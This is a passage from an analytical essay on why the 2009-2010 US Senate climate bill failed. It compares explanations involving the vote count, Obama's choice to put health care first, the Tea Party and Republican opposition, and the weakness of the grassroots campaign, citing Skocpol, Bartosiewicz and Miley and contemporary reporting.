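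Keeping everyone else would have been hard. Max Baucus of Montana had voted against Boxer's bill, and Maria Cantwell of Washington distrusted carbon trading and had her own plan. The other five Democrats who had refused to support the 2008 bill, Debbie Stabenow, Carl Levin, Jim Webb, Claire McCaskill and Sherrod Brown, came from states that still depended on coal power or heavy industry. Congressional and White House aides told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Bayh, McCaskill, Stabenow and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania might have supported Cantwell and Collins's cap-and-dividend bill, but none of the four committed to it.

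The plausible Republicans were these:

| Senator | Reason to expect support | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympia Snowe, Maine | Co-sponsored earlier climate bills; E&E counted her as likely in October 2009 | Did not negotiate seriously with the sponsors in 2010, according to Weiss |
| Susan Collins, Maine | E&E counted her as likely in October 2009 | Was promoting her own bill with Cantwell |
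| Lindsey Graham, South Carolina | Helped write the bill | Left in April and opposed it in June |
| John McCain, Arizona | Co-sponsored three climate bills | Withdrew in February 2009 and faced a primary |
| Richard Lugar, Indiana | Undecided in October 2009; worked well with Obama | Proposed an energy bill without a cap in June 2010 |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Undecided in October 2009; wanted more drilling | Led the June 2010 effort against EPA |
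| George Voinovich, Ohio | Undecided in October 2009; retiring | Joined the boycott of Boxer's bill |
| Judd Gregg, New Hampshire | Undecided in October 2009; retiring | Wrote the 2010 restriction on reconciliation |
| George LeMieux, Florida | Undecided in October 2009; not seeking election | Never committed himself |

To win seven of these nine, the sponsors needed almost every uncertain Republican. Winning four, such as Snowe, Collins, Graham and one other, looked more attainable, but by June Graham had declared his opposition and none of the rest had publicly agreed to support the bill. In Silver's 2009 model, only Snowe and Collins had at least a one-in-ten chance of voting yes, according to Legal Planet's *Forecasting climate votes in the Senate*.

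Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff during the negotiations, later told a private meeting of environmental donors that the groups had promised the president five Republicans and had none. Bartosiewicz and Miley report the remark but do not say which five he meant. Emanuel had reason to blame the groups because others were blaming the White House, but the public record contains no list of five Republicans that would prove him wrong.

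The vote count supports The New Republic's view over Lizza's. Even according to Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010), which urged people to read Lizza's article in full, his own reporting showed that "only a miracle" could have passed the bill. The mistakes he describes are probably why the sponsors lost Graham's name on the bill in April, and with it their best chance of recruiting other Republicans. Without those mistakes, they would still have needed at least three more Republican votes, and probably several Democratic ones.

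## The view that Obama put health care first

Many environmentalists believed that Obama could have found the missing votes if he had started earlier and tried harder. *Why the United States Lacks a Federal Climate Policy*, a working paper, lists his decision to put health care first as one of the two usual explanations for the failure, along with the 60-vote rule. Frank O'Donnell of the advocacy group Clean Air Watch told PBS (2010) that the "single biggest thing" was that the administration had spent most of its political capital (a president's limited stock of popularity, favors and attention) on health care.

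Dan Lashof, who had spent years at NRDC working for a climate bill, gave a fuller version of this view in Grist's *Lessons from Senate climate fail* (2010), six days after Reid abandoned the cap. The White House had assured environmental groups that a quick victory on health care would restore the political capital Obama had spent on the stimulus. Leading members of Congress thought they could pass a health law by August 2009, according to The New York Review of Books, which would have left the autumn for the climate bill. Obama did not sign the health law until March 2010, after a long fight that reduced his public support. Congress then turned to financial regulation, and Obama signed the resulting law the day before Reid abandoned the cap. Lashof thought the environmental groups had been too patient throughout.

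Even so, he put most of the blame on Republican leaders and wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether other tactics would have worked. Joe Romm was harsher toward Obama, but in a reply to Skocpol that thinc.blog (2013) reposted, he assigned only 5 percent of the blame to the president, the environmental groups, Senate Democrats, himself and the American public combined. He gave Obama the largest part of that 5 percent.

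### What the White House did

In an October 2008 debate, Obama called health care "priority number two," behind energy. By his first week in office he had reversed the order. The journalist Ron Suskind's book *Confidence Men*, as summarized by Bartosiewicz and Miley, describes a meeting that week between Obama and his advisers on domestic priorities. Peter Orszag, the budget director, had taken his job on the promise that health care would come first, but he now wanted to wait until the deficit was smaller. Obama disagreed, and by the end nobody was arguing with him. The group had barely discussed an energy program. Orszag told Suskind that Obama wanted health care reform to be his legacy.

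Obama asked Congress for a cap on carbon in his February 2009 address but sent no bill. Fred Krupp said he and others begged Carol Browner, who ran the White House climate office, to "at least put together a one-pager of what they wanted." In March they received a page of talking points instead, with advice to talk about jobs and the economy and avoid mentioning the climate. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that Browner did not have the backing of Rahm Emanuel, the chief of staff, or David Axelrod, Obama's senior adviser, to push the issue.

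When Emanuel met environmental leaders that fall, he told them that the decision to take up climate legislation would depend on the outcome of the health care fight, according to Frances Beinecke of NRDC. Steve Cochran of EDF remembered him saying, "You need to get me some Republicans." Emanuel would also have settled for less than an economy-wide cap on emissions, perhaps only a rule requiring utilities to get some of their power from renewable sources.

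His attitude may have made the votes harder to get. One critic in Grist argued that senators knew they would have to vote on health care, but nobody told them that a climate vote was certain. Moderate Democrats therefore felt free to say in public that the bill could not get 60 votes, which gave moderate Republicans little reason to risk supporting it.

Environmentalists often contrasted Obama with George H. W. Bush, who sent his White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, to help steer the acid rain law through the Senate. Gray told Bartosiewicz and Miley that environmental laws divide special interests more than parties, and that a president has to settle those conflicts himself. But Bush had an easier task, because Democrats controlled Congress and many of them already wanted an acid rain law. He mainly had to persuade his own party, while Obama had to win over Republican senators. The New Republic's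 *What If McCain Had Been President?* suggests that a President McCain might have signed a climate law, since Republicans would have found his bill harder to attack and most Democrats would have voted for it.

### The defense of Obama

Skocpol interviewed people from both campaigns and found it "surreal" that health care reformers had made the same complaints about Obama as cap-and-trade supporters, in nearly the same words. They too thought he was passive and left everything to congressional committees. Emanuel was also rude to them, especially when they wanted to run advertisements against Democrats who were stalling. If Obama behaved the same way toward both bills and one passed, his behavior alone cannot explain why the other failed.

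She also points out that the climate bill moved faster than health care reform in 2009. The health care dates below come from a timeline by Skocpol and Jacobs in *Reaching for a New Deal*, a collection of studies of Obama's first two years.

| Step | Climate | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| First approval by a Senate committee | 5 November 2009 | 15 July 2009 |
| Passage by the House | 26 June 2009 | 7 November 2009 |
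| Obama's speech to Congress on the subject | None | 9 September 2009 |
| Passage by the Senate | None | 24 December 2009 |
| Obama's own detailed proposal | None | 22 February 2010 |

Obama published no specific health care plan until a month before he signed the law, so the lack of a White House climate bill was not unusual. He also worked hard for Waxman-Markey. He invited 36 House Democrats to the White House to ask for their votes, then telephoned members for days. During the annual picnic for Congress on 25 June, he spent much of the time in the Oval Office with undecided members, who thought they had come to have their pictures taken. According to the head of one environmental group, he told them, "I need you on this vote tomorrow." An aide to Markey told Eric Pooley that the bill "would not have passed without the White House."

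Skocpol's comparison works less well for the Senate, where health care was ahead by July. Obama promoted the health care bill in a speech to a joint session of Congress and a televised meeting with Republicans, and in March 2010 he promised to do "everything in my power" to pass it. He did nothing comparable for the climate bill. The Earth Institute's *The Policy Buffet, Part 4* (2010) quotes Tim Dickinson of *Rolling Stone*, who complained that the president had "made no concrete demands of the Senate." Even Skocpol and Jacobs write that the White House never pushed very hard for plans to remake the energy economy.

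Skocpol replies that Obama stayed out of the climate negotiations deliberately. His advisers kept him out of the bargaining over any bill until it was close to a majority, then sent him in to collect the last votes. The climate bill never got that close in the Senate. His critics would say that it never got close because he stayed away, and the record isn't enough to fully settle whether they are right. But Skocpol doubts that Obama could have persuaded Republican senators when Krupp, who had won some of them over in the past, could not. The New Republic adds that pressure from the White House did not seem to work on possible swing votes such as Scott Brown.

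Joseph Aldy, who worked on climate policy in the White House, gave Bartosiewicz and Miley another reason for the White House's silence. Waxman's staff and the environmental groups had asked the administration not to "make a lot of noise on where we differ." Obama's first budget outline proposed cutting emissions to 14 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and auctioning all the allowances. Waxman wanted to open with a deeper cut and negotiate downward, and he was offering free allowances to win over Democrats from coal states. If Obama had published a one-page plan of his own positions, he would have weakened Waxman's negotiating position on the target and alarmed those Democrats. He would also have contradicted the Blueprint, which Krupp had helped to write. The plan would have helped Krupp only if Obama had also changed his policy.

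Aldy was defending his own colleagues, but Lashof's account supports him on this point. The budget outline counted on revenue from the auctions, and opponents immediately attacked this as a tax that would move money from the industrial Midwest to the coasts. Lashof thought this mistake ruled out reconciliation, though he conceded that divisions among Democrats might have done so anyway. He wanted Obama to lead more, but he thought the budget outline, the closest thing to a White House climate plan in 2009, did the bill some harm.

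### The recession and public pressure

The political scientist Judith Layzer emphasized the economy in *Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean-Energy Agenda*, her chapter in the collection by Skocpol and Jacobs. Skocpol praises the chapter as a careful analysis of events in Congress and the White House and draws on it in her own report. But she does not think the recession made a climate law impossible, because health care reform was just as large and complicated and passed in the same economy. Weiss likewise notes that Obama began with four main domestic goals and achieved the other three, which were economic recovery, health care and financial reform.

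The recession could still have hurt the climate bill more than the others. A cap raises the price of fossil energy, and people who have lost income notice that more than most of the costs of a health care law. Loewentheil (2013) argues in *The Past and Future Politics of U.S. Environmental Reforms* that the recession made energy prices more prominent and strengthened the campaigns warning about them. If the recession was the main obstacle, taking up the climate bill first would not have removed it, because the economy was already shrinking when Obama took office. Unemployment rose from under 8 percent that January to 10 percent in October.

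Loewentheil agrees with the critics that Obama took stronger stands on health care and that this helped the law to pass, but he disagrees about why Obama did so. He argues that Obama chose health care partly because he saw more public support and a stronger national movement behind it. Environmental groups had concentrated on Washington, and Loewentheil thinks this strategy gave Obama less reason to choose climate.

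The order of events fits this argument fairly well. By October 2008, before Obama set his priorities as president, health care reformers had persuaded him and more than 70 members of Congress to sign a statement of principles. But powerful senators also influenced him. Max Baucus, who chaired the Finance Committee, wrote to Obama the day after the election urging him to put health care first, and published a detailed plan a week later. Climate legislation had no comparable sponsor in the Senate. In Suskind's account, Obama wanted a legacy, which suggests that personal conviction also played a part.

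### If climate had gone first

The New Republic makes a good case for putting climate before health care. Congress can repair a health care system at any time, but carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and some of the damage is permanent. The magazine's objection to that order was practical, since nobody could promise 60 votes for a climate bill even right after the stimulus.

*Learning from past climate policy failures* reproduces prices from a betting market at the time, which show the bill's chances declining after the summer of 2009, as the health care fight grew. The Tea Party protests also spread that summer, so either or both could have caused the decline. Asking which senators might have voted differently is more useful than looking at the prices.

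| Senators | Position before the health care fight | What an earlier climate vote might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | Gave up his own bill by the end of February 2009 | Probably nothing |
| Bayh, Lincoln, Ben Nelson, Pryor and Rockefeller | Refused to support the 2008 bill | Little, unless they got much better terms |
| Snowe and Collins | Voted to end debate in 2008 | Perhaps firm support, before Collins had her own bill to promote |
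| Graham | Had not yet joined the effort | No quarrel over immigration and no oil spill, but the same conservative anger |
| Undecided Democrats | Uncommitted | Less fatigue, and more time before the 2010 election |

Supporters of an earlier push can cite the dozen Republican senators who were on record as favoring some kind of action on climate, according to Policy Options' *Obama and Climate Policy Reform* (2011). That list is generous, since only seven Republicans had voted to end debate in June 2008, and four of them had left the Senate by the time Obama took office. A fifth, Mel Martinez of Florida, resigned in September 2009, so only Snowe and Collins remained of the seven.

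The most favorable moment was the autumn of 2009. The House had passed its bill, and from late September until early February Democrats and their allies had 60 senators able to vote. Mary Landrieu and the five Democrats in the second row of the table all later voted to cancel EPA's finding on greenhouse gases. If Democrats had taken up climate that autumn and lost only those six, they would have had 54 votes, or 57 with Snowe, Collins and Graham. That count assumes they would have won over doubters such as Baucus and Maria Cantwell. They would still have needed three more votes from the six Democrats or from other Republicans. An earlier start would have narrowed the gap, but closing it would have taken further concessions. The New Republic compares cap-and-trade in 2009 to health care in 1994, when many Democratic senators wished Bill Clinton would leave the subject alone.

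Debating climate first would have put health care at great risk. The Senate passed the health care bill on 24 December with exactly 60 votes, all from Democrats and their allies, and Scott Brown won his election 26 days later. A climate debate of a few weeks could easily have delayed the vote until after Democrats lost their sixtieth seat. Because the Senate had already acted, the House could approve the same text in March and leave only the revisions to reconciliation. Without a Senate bill, Democrats would have had to pass the whole law through reconciliation, whose budget rules would probably have excluded much of its regulation of insurers. Brown might not have won without the anger over health care, but a climate fight would have angered many of the same voters.

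A smaller energy bill, like the one Emanuel favored, might have been a better use of the president's influence. Krupp told Bartosiewicz and Miley that a cap on utilities alone would have been nearly as hard to pass as the full cap. A renewable electricity requirement seemed easier to pass. Jeff Bingaman's committee had approved a 15 percent requirement in 2009, and Coal Age's *Cap and Trade Barred from Energy Bill* reported in the summer of 2010 that some Republicans would support one if it included clean coal. But the Senate had little time left by then, and it never passed a renewable electricity requirement.

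## The view that the Tea Party and the Republican shift killed the bill

By the summer of 2010, the sponsors of a Senate bill needed at least four Republican votes, and probably more. Skocpol argues that bargaining among insiders was unlikely to win them. Republicans in Congress had been turning against environmental laws for almost twenty years, and in 2009 the Tea Party made it dangerous for the few remaining moderates to work with Democrats. Some of her evidence supports the view that no campaign of any kind could have won those votes by 2010, though she doesn't go that far.

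### Twenty years of moving apart

The League of Conservation Voters scores every member of Congress each year on votes that leading environmentalists select. A member who always sides with the League gets 100. Skocpol averaged the scores for each party across both chambers.

| Year | Gap in points between the average Democrat and the average Republican |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
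| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

The Republican average last exceeded 30 in 1990, when Congress passed the acid rain law. Voters moved apart much less. From the mid-1990s to 2006, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 10 to 15 points when Gallup asked whether the government spent too little on the environment. Skocpol therefore thinks the pressure on Republican legislators came mainly from business lobbies, anti-tax groups and conservative think tanks. She cites a count of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems, 130 of which had ties to conservative think tanks.

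The League's scores may overstate the change. From the 1990s it selected more votes on climate, so later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. It also counts an absence as a vote against its position, which lowered McCain's scores while he was running for president. Still, the gap more than doubled within ten years, and the scoring probably doesn't explain all of that increase.

Republican leaders had another reason to refuse in 2009. John Boehner in the House and Mitch McConnell in the Senate expected that Obama would get the credit for any bipartisan success, and that Republicans might gain from having opposed him if the economy stayed weak. The 2008 election had also left the party with mostly very conservative districts and states, where many voters thought McCain had lost because he was too moderate.

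### Volunteers and donors

The Tea Party began after 19 February 2009, when Rick Santelli, a financial commentator on CNBC, attacked Obama's plan to help homeowners with their mortgages. Protesters held rallies across the country on 15 April, the day income taxes are due, and about 900 local groups eventually met regularly. Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed activists and attended meetings for a book on the movement. They found genuine volunteers, mostly older, white and conservative, whose local organizers had often first met at a rally. They also found national advocacy groups, such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, that had very rich donors and had lobbied for years for lower taxes and less regulation. These groups encouraged the protests and used them to keep Republican officeholders from compromising.

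David Koch, whose family company owned oil refineries and pipelines, says in PBS Frontline's *The Power of Big Oil* that he and his brother Charles provided the money to start Americans for Prosperity. The group was fighting cap-and-trade before the Tea Party existed. In April 2008, more than 300 people joined its protest on Capitol Hill against the Lieberman-Warner bill, according to Townhall's *Balloon Tour Exposes Cap and Trade Costs* (2008). The group then took a hot-air balloon around the country with the slogan "Cap and Trade Means Lost Jobs, Higher Taxes, Less Freedom." Almost 200 people attended a stop in St. Charles, Missouri, in June 2009, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2009). On a 2010 tour against EPA regulation, the group's "carbon cops" gave people fake citations for mowing their lawns, according to Greenpeace's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation (AFP)*.

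The group's "No Climate Tax" pledge probably put more pressure on legislators than these small crowds did. Signers promised to oppose any climate law that raised the government's net revenue. Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas signed first, in July 2008, according to ThinkProgress' *What Would Happen If Candidates And Elected Officials Were Asked To Sign*. After the 2010 election, Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action* reported that at least 153 representatives and 20 senators in the incoming Congress had signed, none of them Democrats. The pledge still allowed some forms of carbon pricing. Signers could have supported James Hansen's plan, which returned all the money, but the CLEAR Act at first kept a quarter of it and would have needed matching revenue cuts elsewhere.

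The group's president, Tim Phillips, told Frontline that Republicans who flirted with green energy now did so at their "political peril," and added, "we've worked hard to make that so" (Breslow, 2012, *Tim Phillips*). He also said that most big oil companies and utilities had accepted cap-and-trade, and that large public companies rarely gave to his group. Phillips had an interest in presenting the opposition as a popular uprising. Conservatives did confront House Democrats at town hall meetings in August 2009 over health care and their votes for Waxman-Markey, but the oil and coal lobbies were also paying for campaigns that imitated popular protest.

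That month the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, organized "Energy Citizens" rallies in about 20 states. Its president, Jack Gerard, told member companies in a memo that the institute would hire an events company and put a coordinator in each state. He asked the companies to send employees and to include suppliers, contractors and retirees. He wanted several hundred people at each rally, a turnout that "Senators cannot ignore." Greenpeace obtained the memo and published it with a letter from its director, Radford (2009).

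The rally in Houston on 18 August drew more than 3,000 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy and climate rallies*. Krauss and Mouawad (2009) reported in *Oil Industry Backs Protests of Emissions Bill* that many of them were oil company employees bused from their workplaces. In Convenience Store News' *Big Oil Support Protests of Emissions Bill*, James Hackett, chief executive of Anadarko Petroleum, defended the company-financed buses: "If we all drove in cars, it wouldn't look good." Oil workers had a real stake in the bill, but senators could learn little from their attendance about what other constituents thought.

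The coal industry's lobby paid the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm, which hired Bonner & Associates shortly before the House vote to collect letters from community groups. Within hours of starting work, a temporary employee at Bonner produced five forged letters in the name of the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. At a hearing that October, published as the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), Markey said his investigators had found more than a dozen forged letters.

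At least six of the forged letters went to Tom Perriello, a first-term Democrat from Virginia. Kathy Dahlkemper and Chris Carney of Pennsylvania also received some, according to Facing South's *"Clean coal" group behind forged anti-climate bill letters tied to deceptive tactics* (2009). The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote* reported that Bonner fired the employee and that the head of the coal lobby admitted learning of some forgeries the day before the vote. Neither Bonner nor the coal lobby warned the three representatives in time.

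Perriello voted for the bill anyway. Dahlkemper and Carney voted against it, but there is no evidence that the letters swayed them. Candice Miller, a Michigan Republican, told the hearing that her office had received about 10,000 messages on the bill, about 70 percent of them opposed to it. Lobbyists may have prompted some of those too, but a dozen forged letters could not have added much to that opposition.

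### "Cap and tax" and the $3,100 claim

Opponents called the policy "cap and tax." Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was already calling it a tax when the balloon tour began in April 2008, according to his colleague Osorio (2008), in *Cap and trade is a tax*. A bus that toured five states in August 2009 carried the slogan "Stop the National Energy Tax," as DailyFinance's *The dirtiest bus tour in America attacks cap and trade bill* (2009) reported. The comparison was reasonable, since a cap also raises the price of fossil fuels. But Republicans also attached a number to it, $3,100 per household per year, which they reached in two steps:

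1. A 2007 MIT study of earlier cap-and-trade proposals implied that the government could collect $366 billion from allowances in 2015.
2. Dividing that sum by 117 million households gives $3,128.

John Reilly, one of the study's authors, told Republicans that their $3,100 figure was wrong. When they kept repeating it, PolitiFact's *GOP full of hot air about Obama's light switch tax* (2009) gave the claim its worst rating, "Pants on Fire." Two days later, on 1 April 2009, Reilly wrote to Boehner to object. The $366 billion was money that energy users would pay the government, which could return it. Reilly estimated that households would lose an average of $340 after getting that money back, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Hill Heat's *MIT Analysis of Carbon Policy Further Misinterpreted by Weekly Standard* (2009) reported that he revised this in a second letter two weeks later, to $65 in 2015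 and an average of about $800 a year through 2050. Republicans went on using $3,100, and The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, raised the figure to $3,900.

Critics could use Reilly's revision against him, as the American Energy Alliance (2009), which opposed the bill, pointed out. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that he had never denied that households would pay the $366 billion through higher prices. That was true, but a family would lose the full $3,100 only if none of the money came back as rebates, lower taxes or public services. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Waxman-Markey would cost $890 per household in 2020 before any money came back, less than a third of the Republican figure.

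Claims about cost were persuasive, at least in the oil industry's own research. Gerard's memo described a survey in which people first gave their opinion of the bill, then heard that such a law could raise gasoline to around $4 a gallon and eliminate many jobs. Among "policy influentials," opposition rose from 40 to 63 percent. The respondents had heard only one side. Radford pointed out that the $4 figure came from a study's forecast of the price 25 years ahead.

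### What the rallies changed

Protests tend to be largest where voters are already angry, so comparing places with large and small rallies cannot show whether the rallies changed anything. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) instead compared places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on 15 April 2009 with drier ones, adjusting for income, population, past elections and other differences. Rain kept some people home from the rallies that day, and the study treated it as chance after allowing for how often each place gets rain in April.

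| Outcome | Difference in places without rain |
|---|---|
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points higher (the average was 12 percent) |
| Republican share of the 2010 House vote, by county | 1.6 percentage points higher |
| Chance that a Democratic representative retired | 9 percentage points higher |
| Representatives' conservative voting score, 2010 | 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 |

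Dry weather in 2009 also roughly doubled attendance at rallies the next year. This fits Skocpol and Williamson's finding that local groups formed among people who met at protests. Madestam and colleagues estimate that the 2009 rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationally, though they warn the true number could be much smaller.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the climate bill. It amounts to about one more conservative vote out of the 24 used for the score. That might change a wavering member's vote, but it is small compared with the 85-point gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat. The scores cover votes on every subject, and the study did not examine senators. The corresponding result for 2009 was also no longer statistically significant when rain was measured only near the center of each district.

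### Inglis and Castle

Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican with a 93 percent rating from the American Conservative Union, lost his House primary in June 2010. He had voted against Waxman-Markey but proposed a carbon tax that would return its revenue through lower payroll taxes. In a Frontline interview, *Bob Inglis* (Breslow, 2012), he says a crowd of 200 or 300 Republicans booed him when he told them he believed humans were changing the climate. He calls this his "most enduring heresy." He had also opposed sending more troops to Iraq and voted to rebuke a fellow Republican for shouting at Obama. Ebell took credit, saying "Of course we won one!" in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From Frontline, A Look at the Skeptics' Advance*.

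Mike Castle of Delaware was one of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey. He ran for the Senate in 2010 and was the clear favorite, but Christine O'Donnell, a little-known candidate with Tea Party support, beat him in the primary. Skocpol writes that defeats like his sent "a loud, intimidating message to all Republicans." But most of these defeats came too late to explain the bill's failure in the Senate.

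| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By the end of February 2009 | McCain drops his climate bill as J. D. Hayworth considers a primary challenge |
| 15 April 2009 | First nationwide Tea Party rallies |
| 26 June 2009 | 168 of 176 House Republicans vote against Waxman-Markey |
| 24 April 2010 | Graham withdraws from the Senate talks |
| 8 May 2010 | Senator Bob Bennett of Utah loses his party's nomination |
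| 22 June 2010 | Inglis loses |
| 22 July 2010 | Reid abandons the cap |
| 14 September 2010 | Castle loses |

Castle lost his primary almost eight weeks after Reid gave up on the bill, and Graham had already left the talks when Inglis lost his. But Republican senators knew the risk without either example. McCain had backed away at the first hint of a challenger, and Graham had worried from the start about what would happen when Fox News noticed his negotiations.

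The two defeats probably had more effect on the next Congress. Fred Upton of Michigan, a moderate who hoped to chair the House energy committee, disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem. He also joined Americans for Prosperity in lawsuits to stop the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases.

### Whether Republicans had already decided

Most of the Republican opposition predated the Tea Party. No more than seven Republican senators had ever voted for a carbon cap. McCain was already retreating from his support for one when Santelli made his speech, and nearly every House Republican had voted against the bill before the August town halls. Skocpol accepts much of this. She describes the Tea Party as the "enforcer" of a refusal that Boehner and McConnell might not have maintained alone.

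On this account, the Tea Party could have taken away only the votes of the few Republicans who were still open to persuasion. Two of them, Graham and Susan Collins, kept working on climate legislation after the town halls, so a campaign might still have won some Republican votes. But to get four, supporters would have needed Graham, Collins, Olympia Snowe and at least one less likely senator.

Republican unity was also not enough to defeat a bill. The Senate passed the health care law without a single Republican vote, despite opposition from the same leaders and many of the same protesters. The climate bill needed Republican votes because Democrats like Ben Nelson and Jay Rockefeller did not support it. These Democrats had refused to back a cap eight months before the Tea Party began.

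## The view that the campaign lacked grassroots pressure

Members of Congress who went home in August 2009 met angry opponents of the climate bill and very few organized supporters. Skocpol traces this to choices that the bill's supporters had made years earlier. Her argument has four premises:

1. Members of Congress answer to separate states and districts. They will take a hard vote only if organized voters at home want it, and a favorable national poll doesn't make them think so.
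2. Business leaders could no longer deliver Republican votes, because conservative donors and activists had more influence over the party than they did.
3. Opponents of the cap had local groups as well as money. Its supporters had a bargain among insiders and a lot of advertisements.
4. Health care reformers faced the same recession and many of the same protesters, but they had built a national network in advance, and their bill passed.

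She concludes that a carbon cap needs both negotiators in Washington and grassroots pressure, meaning organized demands on legislators from citizens in their own states and districts. The cap also needs to offer those citizens something they can understand and want.

She notes that in many parliamentary countries, business, labor and advocacy groups can strike a bargain and the governing majority will enact it. Bill Clinton tried something similar in 1993, when some 500 people spent months working in private on a 1,243-page health plan that Congress did not pass. She thinks USCAP repeated his mistake.

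Her conclusion is mainly advice for the next campaign. She calls the bill's defeat "quite unsurprising" given the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats, and she doesn't estimate how many senators a better-organized campaign would have won over.

Bartosiewicz and Miley, who interviewed more than 75 people, came to a similar view of the strategy. The large environmental groups saw that public concern about the climate was growing and assumed it would turn into support for a bill when they needed it. Together they had about ten million members, but most did little more than send money. In a survey cited in a 2000 book by the political scientist Robert Putnam, more than half of EDF's members said they did not really think of themselves as members.

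In July 2009, as Barbara Boxer's committee took up the bill, sixty young activists spelled "STRONG" with their bodies in a Senate office building. Chris Miller, Harry Reid's energy adviser, remembered wondering that summer, "Where are all the college students?" He said he had urged the environmental groups to build support among state legislators and attorneys general, who could press their senators.

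Loewentheil notes that the Wilderness Act of 1964, the clean air and water laws of the early 1970s and the Superfund law on toxic waste all followed large public campaigns. Some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, after tens of thousands of local organizers had prepared for it. The environmental groups then became professional organizations that were good at science, lawsuits and lobbying but not set up to mobilize the public. He concludes that defeat in 2010 "was not inevitable," a stronger claim than Skocpol makes.

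The pattern is real, but it doesn't show how much the campaigns themselves contributed. The two parties were much closer on the environment in 1970 than in 2010, so public pressure met far less resistance then. Congress also passed the acid rain program in 1990 after insiders struck a bargain, without a movement on the scale of Earth Day.

### Health Care for America Now

Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations. In the spring of 2008, the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies was considering two proposals. FamiliesUSA, an established consumer group, wanted to work in fifteen closely contested states and leave the content of the reform open. HCAN wanted to work in all fifty states, including the districts of almost every Democrat in Congress, with every member group committed to the same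 demands.

Atlantic chose HCAN and eventually gave it $27 million. Other foundations, individual donors and member groups brought the total to $47 million by 2010. Each organization on the steering committee had to assign two employees to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash. Some smaller groups could pay less. HCAN planned to sign a contract with a lead organization in each state so it could hold someone responsible for every local event.

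Bartosiewicz and Miley describe HCAN's chief aim as a single-payer system, in which the government insures everyone. Skocpol's account, which draws on a book by HCAN's director, Richard Kirsch, is more accurate. HCAN accepted private insurance under stricter rules but demanded a "public option," a government plan that people could choose instead. This put it to the left of many Democratic senators, yet close enough to the bill in Congress to influence the debate. It also attacked the insurance companies by name while other reformers were negotiating with them.

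The climate campaign had field organizers too. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection began in 2006 and hired organizers for a national push in March 2009. After the House vote, the environmental groups set up Clean Energy Works to build support in the Senate. 1Sky had been uniting local groups since 2007.

| | HCAN | Alliance for Climate Protection | Clean Energy Works | 1Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
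| Start of field work | 2008 | March 2009, for the House bill | Late summer 2009 | 2007 |
| Money | $47 million by 2010 | Pledged $300 million over three years for its media campaign | Up to $50 million | About $5 million over three years |
| People in the field | Member groups across fifty states | 80 organizers, later 240 campaign and field staff | About 200 organizers in 28 states | About 2,300 volunteers in 29 states |
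| Main demand | Regulated insurance with a public option | Action on the climate | Action on energy, for jobs and security | Cut emissions to 25 percent below 1990 by 2020 |

The two reports differ on some of the campaign's funding and spending. Skocpol, citing press accounts, says Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertising alone. Paul Tewes, who ran it, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that it received no more than $50 million altogether and spent about 60 percent of that, or roughly $30 million, on media. Skocpol puts the Alliance's funding at $80 million to $100 million a year. Bartosiewicz and Miley found that it spent only $34 million on advertising and promotion in 2009, and less than $2 million in 2010.

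The lower figures are probably more reliable, since one campaign's comes from its head and the other's comes largely from its tax filings. They also show that HCAN and Clean Energy Works had roughly equal budgets, which makes Skocpol's contrast less about money. But HCAN started more than a year earlier and spent more of its money on people who already lived in the places it wanted to influence.

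### What the climate campaign said

Tewes, who had directed Obama's 2008 campaign in Iowa, said the purpose of Clean Energy Works was to "create an atmosphere where it would be more comfortable passing something." It did not lobby for particular provisions. After extensive polling, the environmental groups settled on two messages, energy independence and "green jobs." They sent military veterans around the country by bus to talk about energy independence. The White House was particularly keen on the green jobs message.

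The jobs message was weak. Clean Energy Works claimed that a climate law would create 1.9 million jobs, which its communications director later called "a number cobbled together from a number of reports." Frances Beinecke of NRDC said, "We're not about job creation." Labor unions might have been more convincing, but Jeff Rickert, who had run the AFL-CIO's Center for Green Jobs, found the environmental groups "insular" and thought they should have involved unions more in the negotiations. EDF advertised on Craigslist that August for "progressive activists" at $90 a day.

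Skocpol complains that the advertisements rarely named an opponent or explained how the bill would help a family. Opponents, meanwhile, were telling families that the bill would cost them $3,100 a year. She concedes that climate advertisements were harder to write than health care advertisements, which could show a patient whose insurer had refused to pay for treatment.

Few people knew what the bill was about. Rasmussen, a polling company, asked Americans about cap-and-trade in May 2009. Skocpol reports that 24 percent said they understood the term, while Bartosiewicz and Miley report that 24 percent could identify it as related to environmental issues. If Bartosiewicz and Miley are right, even fewer people knew how a cap would work. The Alliance had been running a national advertising campaign since 2008.

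### After January 2010

According to Skocpol, HCAN proved most useful after Scott Brown's victory in Massachusetts. The public option was dead by then, and many groups on the left had reason to give up, but HCAN dropped its demand for a public option and kept working for the bill. Its local members pressed House Democrats, especially those in their first term, to accept the Senate's text, and urged Democratic senators to use reconciliation for the final changes. In March the House passed the health bill by 219 votes to 212, the same margin as Waxman-Markey, so a few nervous Democrats could have defeated it.

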